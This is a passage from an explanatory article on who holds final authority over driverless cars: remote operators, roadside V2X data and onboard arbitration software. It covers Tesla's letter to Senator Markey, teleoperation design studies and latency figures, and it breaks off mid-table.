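Such a collision check guards against the operator's mistakes, but it can repeat the vehicle's. If a car stopped because it detected an obstacle that doesn't exist, a shared control system may brake for the same false obstacle when the operator tries to drive past it. Brecht and colleagues therefore want remote drivers to be able to overrule the vehicle's perception as they drive. The car could then continue, but the collision check would no longer cover whatever the operator had told the software to ignore.

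### Tesla's last resort

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. In a 26 March 2026 letter to Markey, Karen Steakley, the company's director of public policy and business development, described wider powers for operators than any of the other six companies did. Tesla's operators handle a queue of requests from cars and riders. Internal software assigns each operator to a car, and operators cannot connect to one at will.

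When the automated driving system requests help, an operator may advise it and may also "change the vehicle's trajectory or driving path, should the situation require it". Steakley also lists single commands that let operators change the destination or a waypoint, lock and unlock the doors, reboot systems, and "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed.

The operator takes direct control only after exhausting every other option, to move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla worker. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph if the ADS grants direct access. Elsewhere in the letter, Steakley writes that direct input must begin from a standstill. The two statements are consistent if the software treats any speed up to 2 mph as a standstill, but Steakley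 does not explain the difference.

Tesla calls its set of conditions a "safety envelope". Besides the starting condition, it includes limits on speed and acceleration. The car must also check the connection quality and the health of its own systems before it accepts any command, and Tesla may block certain functions depending on the car's situation.

The ADS can therefore prevent remote driving from starting, but what happens afterwards is less clear. According to Markey's report, every company claimed that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but Steakley makes no such express claim. She does not say whether the car would brake if a remote driver steered it towards a pedestrian. A 10 mph cap makes a bad command less harmful but does not detect it. The envelope may include a check that does, because she presents her list as examples, but the conditions she names concern the car and the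 connection rather than the road ahead.

The veto also has a drawback, because the software is least able to judge whether to grant access when it has misread the scene or partly failed. That may be when the car most urgently needs a remote driver. If the ADS refuses access, the operator can try a reboot or a nudge. If neither works, someone would presumably have to go to the car.

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder is the nearest equivalent among the other companies, though it is slower and gives the operator less freedom to steer.

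Steakley did not answer Markey's questions about how often operators step in, which crashes involved them, or how long messages take to travel, citing trade secrets. Waymo reported a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro put its total delay at a few hundred milliseconds. These three companies say their operators never drive, so delays should matter less for them than for Tesla, the only company whose operators may steer.

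Futurism reports that Markey found Tesla's silence about the number of takeovers "especially concerning" because its staff may drive the cars remotely. Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University, told Wired that companies keep such figures secret because they would reveal how limited the systems still are. She may be right, but the companies that rule out remote driving withheld the same figures, and commercial rivalry would also explain the secrecy.

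Even if Tesla published its early record in Austin, the record would not establish how safe its remote control is. According to Futurism, Electrek reported in January 2026 that Tesla appeared to have people following its robotaxis in other cars. If so, people in those cars may have prevented problems that a remote operator would have missed.

### Remote drivers in China and Europe

In China, Baidu introduced remote driving to replace the safety driver in the car. At its 2020 annual conference, the company showed Apollo Go robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel, supported by a "Remote Driving Service". According to Electronic Design's *Autonomous Driving Demo Uses Just a 5G Remote Backup Driver*, operators could access a car in an emergency or when its software could not handle a situation. Baidu said every operator had completed more than 1,000 hours of cloud-based driving training, as Technology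 Magazine's *Baidu demonstrates automated vehicles and 5G remote driving* reported.

Baidu evidently continued to use remote driving after the launch. A later, undated account from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School says that a remote driver in Baidu's support centre in Wuhan gets involved when the automated driving system needs assistance. The term "remote driver" is some evidence that Baidu uses remote driving, because the author distinguishes it from remote assistance. These accounts do not establish whether the car can refuse the Wuhan driver's commands.

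Waymo also writes in its letter to Markey that, unlike other US and Chinese companies, it has never used remote teleoperation. This remark comes from a competitor and names no companies, so it doesn't show whether Pony.ai or WeRide, two other Chinese robotaxi developers, have used it.

Driverless shuttle designs in Europe have tended towards remote assistance. An engineer at EasyMile, a shuttle developer, co-wrote the control-centre framework by Wolf and colleagues. The general framework includes remote driving, but the team also produced a version for Germany, where, they wrote in 2025, the law still prohibited remote driving of automated vehicles. According to Schimpe, German law when he wrote instead allowed a "technical supervisor" to clear a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposed or suggest another, and the ADS had to validate either one before carrying it out. By 2023 EasyMile was working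 with DriveU, a teleoperation company, to add remote assistance to its shuttles.

Remote driving has developed alongside this in Germany. Fernride, a German start-up, and Volkswagen tested remotely driven trucks on the carmaker's premises in Wolfsburg. In early 2023 another start-up, Vay, obtained clearance to drive cars remotely on public roads without a safety driver on board. Unlike a robotaxi's remote operator, who steps in for an ADS, Vay's remote driver does the driving from the start, so she has no automated plan to overrule.

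Of these accounts, only Tesla's is both first-hand and from 2026. The evidence that Baidu, Fernride and Vay let people drive remotely is older, and companies can change such arrangements quickly.

### What eight experts preferred

Brecht and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich looked for the smallest set of designs that could deal with most of a vehicle's difficulties. They started from an analysis of 2,629 cases in which automated driving was switched off during California tests between December 2020 and November 2021. They judged that a remote operator could in principle resolve about 79 per cent of these cases, including those caused by errors in detecting objects or planning a path, but not those caused by failed actuators or faulty software components. The software of 2026 makes different mistakes, so the share may well have changed.

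At a workshop, eight experts from research and industry then watched five simulated scenes in which a car got stuck, and rated six designs for each. They judged how long the operator would need, how dangerous a mistake by the operator would be, and how well the design would cope with a poor network. They also rated mental demand and "controllability", meaning how well the operator can recognise a critical situation and respond to it. The table shows how they ranked the designs in each scene, with 1 as the best and some ties.

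| Scene | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory | Waypoints | Choice of paths | Perception correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacle in bad weather | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Roadworks missing from the map | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Parked car and a solid centre line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Left turn across busy traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

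Perception correction came first or last in every scene. It works well when a single perception error is holding the car up. In the left turn, the car has perceived the traffic correctly but fails to use a gap, so the operator has nothing to correct. Half the experts thought the method could not solve that scene. Its joint first place at the solid line is surprising, because the car has not misperceived anything there either. The experts may have assumed that the operator could also edit the car's map, an extension that Brecht and colleagues describe.

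Averaged over the scenes, perception correction was the fastest design, the least demanding and the most robust against network problems, but it ranked last for controllability. Direct control ranked first for controllability and last on every other measure. After sending a label, an operator can do little if the situation changes. A remote driver can still brake or swerve, but can also cause more damage with a wrong movement. Choosing from a menu of paths carried the lowest risk from an operator's mistake.

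The experts ranked shared control highest overall because it could be applied to the widest range of scenes. The team recommends combining it with perception correction and the menu of paths.

The experts rated speed on the generous assumption that an operator could disconnect as soon as she had sent a label or chosen a path. But Wolf and colleagues require her to monitor the car when it leaves its design domain, and she would then save much less time.

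The ratings come from only eight people, who did not drive anything in the workshop. Diermeyer, one of the paper's authors, helped invent perception modification. Experiments partly support the ratings. Brecht and colleagues cite studies in which shared control led to fewer collisions than direct control, and one in which perception modification put less mental load on operators. In a simulation, trajectory guidance was less affected by latency than direct control but took longer. Researchers had compared the other designs only with direct control, not with one another.

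### Fourteen operators and a tablet

Tener and Lanir, at the University of Haifa, built a 175-screen prototype of a tablet interface to examine how an operator would give commands without driving. When a car gets stuck, the interface suggests commands that fit the apparent cause, such as "Bypass from Left", "Progress Slowly" or "Reroute". A second tab lists every command, in case the software misidentifies the cause. The operator can also plot a route on a map, label an object, or switch to a steering wheel and pedals at the same desk. An indicator shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control.

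Fourteen people tested the prototype in video calls of about 90 minutes. Twelve had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and two had helped to develop such systems. They had to get a car past a police roadblock, into heavy traffic and round a static obstacle, trying several commands in each scene.

All but one participant considered commands of this kind a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. On a standard usability questionnaire, where 1 is best and 7 is worst, the prototype averaged 2.78, compared with a benchmark of 2.82 from 21 earlier studies. Participants rated its usefulness better than the benchmark and the quality of its information worse.

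The participants' objections are more informative about final authority than their scores. One participant estimated that commands would suffice in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would need manual driving. Four preferred a steering wheel for the busy junction. One of them said she wanted the car to act immediately and wanted to be able to change what it was doing, for instance if a motorcycle appeared. The experts in the Munich workshop also favoured remote driving for turning through traffic.

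Five participants wanted Tener and Lanir to refine the "Progress Slowly" command. One asked whether the car would creep forward and stop, or move a fixed distance. An unclear command can produce a disagreement that neither the operator nor the software detects. For example, the operator might expect the car to stop after two metres while the software treats the command as permission to enter the junction.

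The prototype consisted of still images, so participants could not judge how fast other vehicles were moving. It also had almost no error handling, so they had little chance to experience a vehicle rejecting an instruction. Tener and Lanir did not compare the tablet with remote driving. The study is good evidence that experienced operators would accept such an interface, but it does not show that they would make safer decisions with it.

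### Faster recovery and a thinner view of the road

Giving the operator more power is most useful when a stopped vehicle is itself a hazard. A car blocking a tram line cannot wait half an hour for a field worker, and if a false alarm stopped it, an operator who can only advise may be unable to move it. More power also helps when a situation calls for human judgement. Schimpe gives the example of a police officer directing traffic at a junction, whose gestures a person understands at once but developers find hard to teach to software.

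An operator with that understanding may still see less than the vehicle's sensors detect. Her video may be distorted or reduced in quality, and she can't feel the car move. She also joins at short notice, without having watched the scene develop. Three of Tener and Lanir's participants worried that an interface resembling a driving game might make operators careless.

The link adds a further cost, which grows with speed. Let *v* be the speed of the car, *r* the operator's reaction time, *l* the time that the image and the command spend in transit, and *a* the braking rate. From the moment a hazard appears in front of the camera, the car travels

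*v*(*r* + *l*) + *v*²/(2*a*)

before it stops. Suppose that the operator reacts in one second and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Waymo's median latency, counted once in each direction, gives 0.3 seconds for *l*. At 10 mph the car needs about 8 metres to stop, and the link accounts for 1.3 of them. At 30 mph it needs about 35 metres, including 4 for the link. A median also hides the slowest messages. If the connection fails altogether, no command arrives and the car has to stop by itself.

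Schimpe notes that 5G networks can bring total latency well below 200 milliseconds, but that even this delay impairs remote driving. A remote driver depends on an unbroken stream of data in both directions. An operator who labels an object or picks a path sends one message, so a short delay affects her less.

Tesla caps direct remote control at 10 mph, which keeps stopping distances short enough for an operator to move a car out of a junction or off a tram line. The cap also makes direct control unsuitable for rejoining fast traffic. On a motorway, a car moving at 10 mph would be nearly as dangerous as a stationary one, so an operator could safely use direct control only to reach the nearest shoulder.

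## Roadside and traffic data: information or command

A driverless car can also receive data from traffic signals, cameras on lamp posts and traffic-management centres. In the van scene, a camera above the street might show that the half-hidden object in the oncoming lane is a cyclist, which would settle the dispute before the car or the operator acted. But if the camera's software is wrong, the car must reconcile a third account with the other two, and its designers have to decide how much authority to give it.

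### What a road can send

Engineers call this exchange of data V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything". The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes a transmitter inside a traffic signal that sends an approaching car the signal's current state and the time until it changes, a service called signal phase and timing. Roads can also send warnings. According to e4ds' *Is autonomous vehicle possible without detailed maps and V2X road infrastructure?*, South Korea's system transmits notices of accidents and congestion over a dedicated radio band.

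Shi and colleagues devised their test for human operators, but it is also useful to sort machine messages by the stage at which a vehicle processes them.

| Message | Example | Stage | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal phase and timing | Green, eight seconds left | Sense | The car misjudges whether it may cross |
| Hazard or closure notice | Right lane closed after a crash | Sense | The car makes a needless detour or enters a closed lane |
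| Detected objects | A cyclist behind the van | Sense | The car waits for nobody or overlooks somebody |
| Speed advice or a new route | Slow to 25 mph to reach the next green | Plan | The car loses time |
| Trajectory | A path with a speed for each part | Act, if the car simply follows it | The car follows a bad path |
| Direct command | Brake now | Act | The car carries out the mistake |

The messages near the top of the table are the most technically established. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that existing message standards mainly cover data from vehicles and traffic signals. Its team had to go beyond these standards so that a model junction could send trajectories and commands to small test vehicles.

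### Data the vehicle may discount

Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford that closed in 2022, tested its cars with roadside data but treated it as "additional sensing input". It told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) that it was building cars for the world "as the world is, not as we'd like it to be". Participants in ITS America's *Automated Vehicle Standing Advisory Committee Cross Industry Report* (2021) likewise generally saw no need for special infrastructure programmes, because developers were designing vehicles for ordinary roads across the country. They gave priority to keeping those roads in good repair. They still wanted the data, and strongly opposed a federal decision to give some of the V2X radio spectrum to other uses.

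A Korean transport ministry official, Chang-Ki Kim, told e4ds that vehicle sensors alone can make automated driving possible, but that combining them with roadside data would bring it sooner. The second claim is hard to reconcile with treating roadside data as optional, because a car that can enter service early only with that data depends on it. If such a car loses the connection, it is outside its operational design domain and must at least be able to stop safely by itself.

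In practice, "input" usually means that the vehicle merges two lists of objects. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) describes feeding roadside detections into the driving software of an autonomous shuttle. The display shows the shuttle's detections in red boxes and the roadside sensors' detections in green ones. Because the roadside sensors stand higher, they can detect people and vehicles that are hidden from the shuttle.

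A cautious way to merge the lists is to let roadside data add objects but never remove them. If a roadside camera reports a cyclist whom the shuttle cannot detect, the shuttle slows down, and a false report delays it by a few seconds. If the camera reports nothing where the shuttle's lidar has found a pedestrian, the shuttle still stops, because the camera may have a dirty lens. This rule lets roadside data prevent the shuttle from moving. It also causes more false alarms, since the shuttle now stops for phantom obstacles from two systems instead of one.

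### A green message and a red light

Suppose a traffic signal broadcasts green while the car's camera detects red. The camera may have detected the light for the turning lane, or low sun may have caused an error. The signal's controller may also be misconfigured, assigning the green phase to the wrong lane.

The message may also be late. A car 100 metres from the stop line at 30 mph needs about 7.5 seconds to reach it. If the signal reports eight seconds of green left, the car will just make it, but if that report is one second old, the light will change half a second before the car arrives. A timestamp lets the car correct for the delay, provided its clock and the signal's agree and the signal keeps to its announced timing.

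How much more reliable than the camera would the message have to be before the car should trust it and go? Let *c* be the probability that the camera misreads the light and *m* the probability that the message is wrong. If red and green are equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the odds that the light is really green are

*c*(1 − *m*) : *m*(1 − *c*),

which is close to *c* : *m* when both errors are rare. Going does less harm than waiting only if these odds exceed *H*/*D*, the harm from crossing on red divided by the harm from a needless wait. If that ratio is again a thousand and the camera errs once in 1,000 readings, the message may err no more than about once in a million.

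Few designers could show that, so the car should stop. It should also stop when the message is red and the camera detects green. The software has to compare the two early, because gentle braking from 30 mph takes about 30 metres, and if it detects a mismatch late, the car could have to brake hard with another car behind it.

If the conflict persists, the car can look for other evidence, such as whether the crossing traffic is moving, or ask a remote operator. The operator might notice at once that the software has been reading the wrong lamp. But if glare is the cause, she may see the same washed-out picture.

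Lee, in *Autonomous Vehicle Receiving 'Real-Time Traffic Light Information' Achieves First Successful Intersection Driving*, reports a Korean trial in which a car crossed a junction without using cameras. The signal controller sent its status to a centre run by the Road Traffic Authority, which passed it to the car over the mobile network. The trial showed that the data could arrive in time to be useful. But a car that relies on the broadcast alone has no second reading of the light to compare it with, so it has no direct way to notice a false green.

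### Garages, factories and depots

Automated valet parking gives the building much more control over the car. Bosch equipped the P6 garage at Stuttgart Airport, and Mercedes-Benz equipped the cars. Cameras find vacant spaces and monitor the driving area, according to Bosch's *Driverless parking from Hamburg to Munich*. Fleet Auto News' *Driverless available parking at Stuttgart Airport* explains that the car converts the information it receives into driving manoeuvres and can drive itself up and down the ramps. Bosch says the car stops when the garage's sensors detect an obstacle and continues only once the route is clear.

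The car still controls its own steering and brakes, but whether it stops or continues depends on what the garage detects. The garage releases the car to continue much as a human operator would, but automatically and many times on a single trip. If the garage's sensors miss an obstacle, nothing will stop the car unless it has a working check of its own.

The project has expanded in small steps. In 2019 the two companies obtained a permit to run development vehicles without human oversight in the garage of the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart. The later approval for P6 extended to privately owned cars, although according to Traffic Technology Today's *Bosch and Mercedes-Benz driverless parking system approved for commercial use*, the first users needed an S-Class or EQS built since July 2022 with the right optional service. Bosch said it planned to equip several hundred garages worldwide within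 a few years.

Factory and depot marshalling applies the same idea to new cars leaving a production line or trucks moving between loading bays. A central computer plans the movements, and the vehicles carry them out.

Central control suits such sites because the owner can install enough sensors to leave no blind spots, keep the map up to date and admit only compatible vehicles. Speeds are low, so a car that loses its connection can stop within a short distance, and a stopped car in a garage is mostly an inconvenience. On a public road, a central system would have to use sensors from many suppliers to direct cars from many manufacturers among pedestrians and human drivers who receive no commands, and stopping may be dangerous.

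Central planning can also be useful beyond parking. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* argues that a junction planning for several vehicles together can find nearly the best solution for the whole group, whereas each vehicle alone plans only for itself. This works best when every vehicle obeys. If a cyclist ignores the plan or doesn't know about it, the junction must leave margins much like those the cars would have left anyway.

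### What China gives to the road

China has gone further than most countries in building roads that send data to cars. Its "vehicle-road-cloud integration" programme covers 20 pilot cities. AFPBB News' *世界スマートコネクテッドカー大会 「車・道路・クラウド一体化」に注目* (2025), which carries a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, lists signal information, accident warnings, shared perception and cooperative emergency collision avoidance among the programme's ten chosen functions.

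According to *效率提升 300%，长安汽车数实融合无人化测试系统亮相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, roadside devices cover the vehicle's blind spots, and the cloud supplies a picture of the wider traffic and information for coordinated planning. The vehicle combines all this with its own perception and makes the decision. This account leaves final authority with the vehicle, although it also describes the whole as a system for joint perception, decision-making and control.

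Accounts from Chongqing suggest that roadside systems play a stronger role there. People's Daily Online's *Chongqing's 'digital roads' serve as training grounds for smarter vehicles* describes a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing in a 50-kilometre test network. Roadside sensors detected the movement and sent data to the cloud, which triggered "a command for the vehicle to slow down and yield". The city also promotes "control services" in the zone. The article is state media writing for a general audience, and the "command" may have been a warning that led the car's own software to brake. Even a true command to yield would only veto the car's decision to proceed.

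The programme's size also limits what the road can control, because a junction cannot coordinate traffic by command if most cars cannot receive its messages. According to an industry ministry official quoted in 聯合新聞網's *推動智駕 陸智慧汽車測試示範牌照逾2萬張* (2026), the pilot cities have installed more than 60,000 sets of equipment, which serve over 100,000 vehicles. IT之家's *中国信通院：截至 8 月，国内约 1500 万辆乘用车具备领航驾驶辅助（NOA）功能* (2026) reports that about 2 million passenger cars had terminals for direct V2X communication by August 2026, while about 61 million had Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision. Even if all the terminals were in Level 2 cars, only about 3 per cent of those cars would have one.

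### Korea, Germany and Japan

Korean projects mostly aim to give vehicles more information. Ajou University's *Development of a Technology to Enhance Automated Driving Using Infrastructure Guidance* describes software that predicts the paths and manoeuvres of road users. The researchers are testing it at K-City, a test site, and preparing to take it to urban roads. ETRI, a research institute, is working on a single platform to connect vehicles with one another, with pedestrians and with the road, and intends it to support automated driving at Level 4 and above.

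A German project shows how much equipment a detailed view of the road requires. Deutsche Telekom's *Driving autonomously in Berlin* describes about 100 sensors, roughly one every 40 metres, on a test road that originally ran for almost four kilometres. The project could produce around 50 terabytes of data a day, which went to the cloud for analysis and then back to the cars. Telekom says the technology in the vehicle carries out the resulting manoeuvre, but does not make clear whether the car or the cloud chooses it.

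At that density, the 3,000 sets of equipment in an average Chinese pilot city would cover about 120 kilometres of road. The comparison is rough, because one Chinese set may contain several sensors, but it suggests that roadside sensors will continuously cover selected streets long before they cover whole cities.

Chiang (2026) reports in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota are demonstrating systems that combine onboard technology with cloud data, sensors and communications.

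### Seeing round corners and failing together

The best argument for roadside data is that a sensor on the far side of a van can detect what the van hides from a car's cameras. Improved cameras still could not see through the van, and an improved algorithm could only interpret the partial view better. The sensor's data may also help the remote operator, who otherwise sees mostly what the car's cameras see.

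The same connection can spread one mistake to many vehicles. A signal that broadcasts the wrong phase sends that error to every car relying on it, whereas a camera that misreads a light endangers one car. The original Berlin test road carried an average of 2,500 vehicles an hour, or 60,000 a day. If all of them had relied on one faulty signal, an hour's error could have affected thousands of people.

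An attacker could exploit this by forging messages. Digital signatures let a car reject messages from an unknown sender, but they don't prove that the content is true. A genuine controller with the wrong settings will still sign a message that falsely reports a green light. An attacker who only jams the radio can't produce such a message, but he can stop any car that needs the data to drive.

Power cuts can also disable signals, roadside sensors and communications at the same time. During the San Francisco outage of December 2025, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. The company had designed them to treat dark signals as four-way stops. A car that needed a broadcast to cross would not have had that fallback.

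### How a roadside message differs from an operator's instruction

Unlike an operator giving remote assistance, a traffic signal transmits constantly to every equipped vehicle in range, whether or not any of them is uncertain.

This makes its reliability easier to measure. Each time a car has a clear view of the light, its software can compare the camera's reading with the broadcast, and a fleet can pool the results. If 1,000 independent comparisons produce no disagreement, a standard statistical rule puts the error rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, the level in the earlier example, would take about three million comparisons without a disagreement. That is a lot for one junction, but a large fleet could conceivably collect that many across a city. A company can't test an operator's answers in the same way, because cars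 mostly send her scenes that their software can't interpret.

Even a reliable traffic signal keeps broadcasting red when a police officer waves traffic through. The broadcast is accurate, but a remote operator watching the officer would know that the vehicle should not follow it.

Some systems combine features of both. *Risk-Adaptive Edge--Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a design in which the car asks for help only when its software judges that it needs it, but an AI model in the cloud answers instead of a person. The model recommends a manoeuvre but cannot set the steering, throttle or brakes. Fixed rules on board check the recommendation before the car acts on it, and automatic emergency braking can still intervene afterwards. Shi and colleagues also mention the possibility of an automated remote operator, though they limit their definitions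 to humans. A fleet could put far more questions to such a model than to 70 people, so the onboard check would have to catch the model's mistakes without a human driver or remote operator.

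## How the vehicle's software checks a remote instruction

When a remote instruction arrives, the vehicle usually has its own plan, even if only to wait. The onboard software chooses between competing plans in a process engineers call arbitration. Arbitration determines who has final authority in practice, because an operator's instruction moves the car only if the software selects it. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey described this software in detail, so the clearest public example comes from university research.

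### An arbitration graph with a place for the operator

In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) added remote help to an automated car's decision-making software using an arbitration graph. The graph contains behaviours, each of which computes a trajectory for one kind of manoeuvre, and "arbitrators" that choose among them.

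Every behaviour has an invocation condition, which determines whether it may start, and a commitment condition, which determines whether it may continue. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) gives the example of a lane change to the left. The lane change may start if the car can legally enter the lane on its left and has enough room there, and it may continue as long as that lane stays clear.

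When several behaviours are available in city driving, the arbitrator in the KIT and Munich software gives each one a penalty score and chooses the one with the lowest. At the top level, the software instead takes the first available option on a fixed list, in the order shown in the table. The table's last three rows come from Spieker and colleagues, because Le Large and colleagues left these fallback layers out of their diagram for simplicity.

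| Order | Behaviour | When the software uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleoperation | After 25 seconds at a standstill, until the operator hands back control |
| 2 | Ordinary driving, such as following or changing lanes | When the conditions for a manoeuvre hold |
| 3 | Continue the last manoeuvre | When ordinary driving briefly yields no usable trajectory |
| 4 | Fail-safe trajectory | When the last manoeuvre is no longer suitable or safe |
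| 5 | Emergency stop | When every other option has failed |

Teleoperation has priority over ordinary driving but cannot interrupt it, because the car must stand still for 25 seconds before teleoperation can start. An operator who sees a moving car heading for a fallen cable could not use teleoperation to stop it. Once teleoperation is active, ordinary driving cannot resume until the operator agrees. The emergency stop ranks last because it is the crudest option, and the software should use it only when no better one remains.

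The car stays stopped while the operator studies the scene. She sees the video, the software's model of the surroundings and the limits on the planner. One limit is a point on the road that the car must not pass, written as θ ≤ θ_stop, where θ is the car's progress along its path. The others are the left and right edges of the area the car may use. When the operator changes a limit, the planner computes a new trajectory and the car sends it to her for approval. If she rejects it, she adjusts the limits again. If she approves it, the car drives while she watches, ready to stop it.

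Le Large and colleagues demonstrated this in two simulated scenes. In the first, the software mistook a steaming manhole cover for an obstacle. The car stopped after 6 seconds and requested help at 31 seconds. The operator moved the stopping point beyond the steam at 57 seconds, approved the resulting trajectory at 61 and handed back control at 78. The car stood still for 55 seconds, including a programmed 25-second wait before it requested help. In the second scene, a concrete barrier had fallen off a truck and blocked a lane with solid lines on both sides. The operator drew an area on the shoulder, the software added it to the drivable road, and the planner found a way past the barrier.

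The demonstration showed that developers can add a remote operator to an existing system without rewriting its planner. It did not measure safety. Both scenes were simple, and neither included a mistake by the operator or a road user who appeared after she gave her approval. In the manhole scene, the car drove through something that its perception software still classified as an obstacle, and the altered limit stayed in force until the operator handed back control. The earlier concern about a pedestrian stepping into the steam therefore applies here too.

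As a possible remedy, Spieker and colleagues propose checking trajectories before the car carries them out. The arbitrator selects the best available behaviour, gets a trajectory from it and passes that to a separate verifier. If the trajectory fails, the arbitrator tries the next behaviour. The verifier checks whether the trajectory is physically possible for the car and obeys traffic rules. Each behaviour must also supply a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every place other road users could reach under worst-case assumptions. Only the emergency stop skips the verifier, so that the car always has an action available.

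To test the verifier in simulation, the team loosened the conditions for a lane change. Without verification, the car began to change lanes in front of a fast vehicle at 1.9 seconds and crashed at 5.3 seconds. With verification, it stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed.

A verifier that enforces traffic rules would reject the trajectory along the shoulder, which the operator approved because the normal rule left no way past. Designers therefore have to decide which checks the operator can waive. One sensible option is to let her waive the rule about the solid line but not the test for collisions with moving road users. Le Large and colleagues plan to add verification to operator-assisted trajectories but have not yet demonstrated it.

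### From arrival to execution

The companies' letters and the research designs together suggest a general sequence of checks, although no company has published a complete one. Suppose an operator tells a car to pass a parked van on the left, across a double yellow line.

The vehicle must first verify who sent an instruction. According to May Mobility's letter to Markey, its vehicles require mutual certificate authentication, in which each end of the connection proves its identity to the other. Waymo limits each operator's account to the functions that operator is certified to perform, so even a genuine employee cannot send an instruction without the right qualification.

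The software next checks the age of the message. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, but the letter does not say when a command expires. A sensible time limit depends on the content. "The left lane is closed" may stay true for hours, but "the oncoming lane is empty" can become false within seconds, since a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in three seconds. A single limit would be too short for the first message or too long for the second.

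The software then compares the instruction with the vehicle's own state. The van may have left, or the car may have moved on by itself, so "pass on the left" now refers to a different obstacle. A steering fault would also be a reason to refuse, and Tesla's safety envelope includes a health check of this kind.

If the message passes these tests, the planner turns it into a trajectory, which the software checks for collisions. The software also has to limit the car's speed and the area the instruction covers. Permission to cross the yellow line should cover only the stretch beside the van and should end once the car is back in its lane. Otherwise the car might treat the line as crossable at the next van too.

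The software has to repeat the collision test during the manoeuvre, because a road that was clear at the start may not stay clear. The operator's approval can also lapse. In the KIT and Munich design, the operator's desk keeps sending the approval signal while the car drives, to avoid problems caused by connection errors. If the signal stops, the software can treat the approval as withdrawn.

The software needs a separate plan for aborting a manoeuvre, because a car that stopped whenever a check failed could end up standing in the oncoming lane. If a cyclist appears when the car has only just crossed the line, the car can stop or pull back behind the van. If the car is already halfway past the van, finishing may be safer.

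### Emergency braking against a remote driver

A remote driver's steering and pedal commands do not pass through the planner, so a check on planned trajectories does not cover them. Shared control adds a check on these commands before they reach the wheels, which can prevent a collision or keep the car on the road.

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found that all the shared-control methods it reviewed use model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the car's movement over a short period ahead. In simplified form, if the remote driver requests a control input *u*₀, the software chooses the input *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*₀)² among those that keep the car clear of obstacles. If *u*₀ is safe, the software applies it unchanged and the driver notices nothing; otherwise it applies the closest safe input. One variant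 treats obstacles as force fields that push the car away.

Automatic emergency braking, which Hans and Walter give as an example of shared control, is simpler. Suppose a remote driver is steering round the van at 10 mph and has not noticed a cyclist. The system brakes only when a collision is imminent, but it does so even if the driver is still pressing the accelerator. This is a veto, because the system can stop the car but cannot steer it. Shared steering control goes further because it can steer the car along a path the driver did not choose.

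Emergency braking is a narrow safeguard. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that it is meant to reduce harm in imminent collisions and may not prevent them. It would also not stop a remote driver from running a red light if no other vehicle was in the way.

These systems show why the order of behaviours in an arbitration graph does not determine who has final authority. Even if teleoperation comes first, a braking system that acts after arbitration can still override the operator. But if the operator can switch that system off, for instance to drive through steam, she has final authority. To find out who prevails, an inspector would need to know every system that can alter a command before it reaches the wheels, and who can disable each one.

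### How delay affects driving and advice

Onboard braking also avoids the delay of the wireless link. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the following one-way latencies, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
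| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | Not given |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's report treats these figures as averages, although Waymo's are medians. May Mobility's worst-case latency is at least three and a half times its typical latency. The companies may also have measured different things. Motional's video takes almost four times as long to reach the operator as the operator's instructions take to reach the vehicle, perhaps because the first figure includes video processing time.

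Processing can account for most of the video delay. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) flashed a light at a camera and measured how long the flash took to appear on a screen. It took 150 to 160 milliseconds in the laboratory, and the 5G network in the Italian city of Modena added only about 18 to 20. A company that quoted the network delay alone could report about a ninth of the delay its operators experience. The laboratory delay was at or above the top of the 100 to 150 millisecond range that, according to the team, developers of remote driving usually aim for.

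*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a slightly longer delay in an earlier test, averaging 202 milliseconds from camera to screen over 5G. The measurement was accurate only to within about 50 milliseconds because the researchers compared clocks on two filmed monitors. They concluded that their system was suitable for remote driving below 20 km/h (about 12 mph).

The earlier stopping calculation used Waymo's median latency and harder braking. Suppose instead that messages take 0.25 seconds each way and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The remote driver still reacts in one second. The table shows each part of the stopping distance in metres.

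| Speed | Travelled during transmission | Travelled during her reaction | Travelled while braking | Total |
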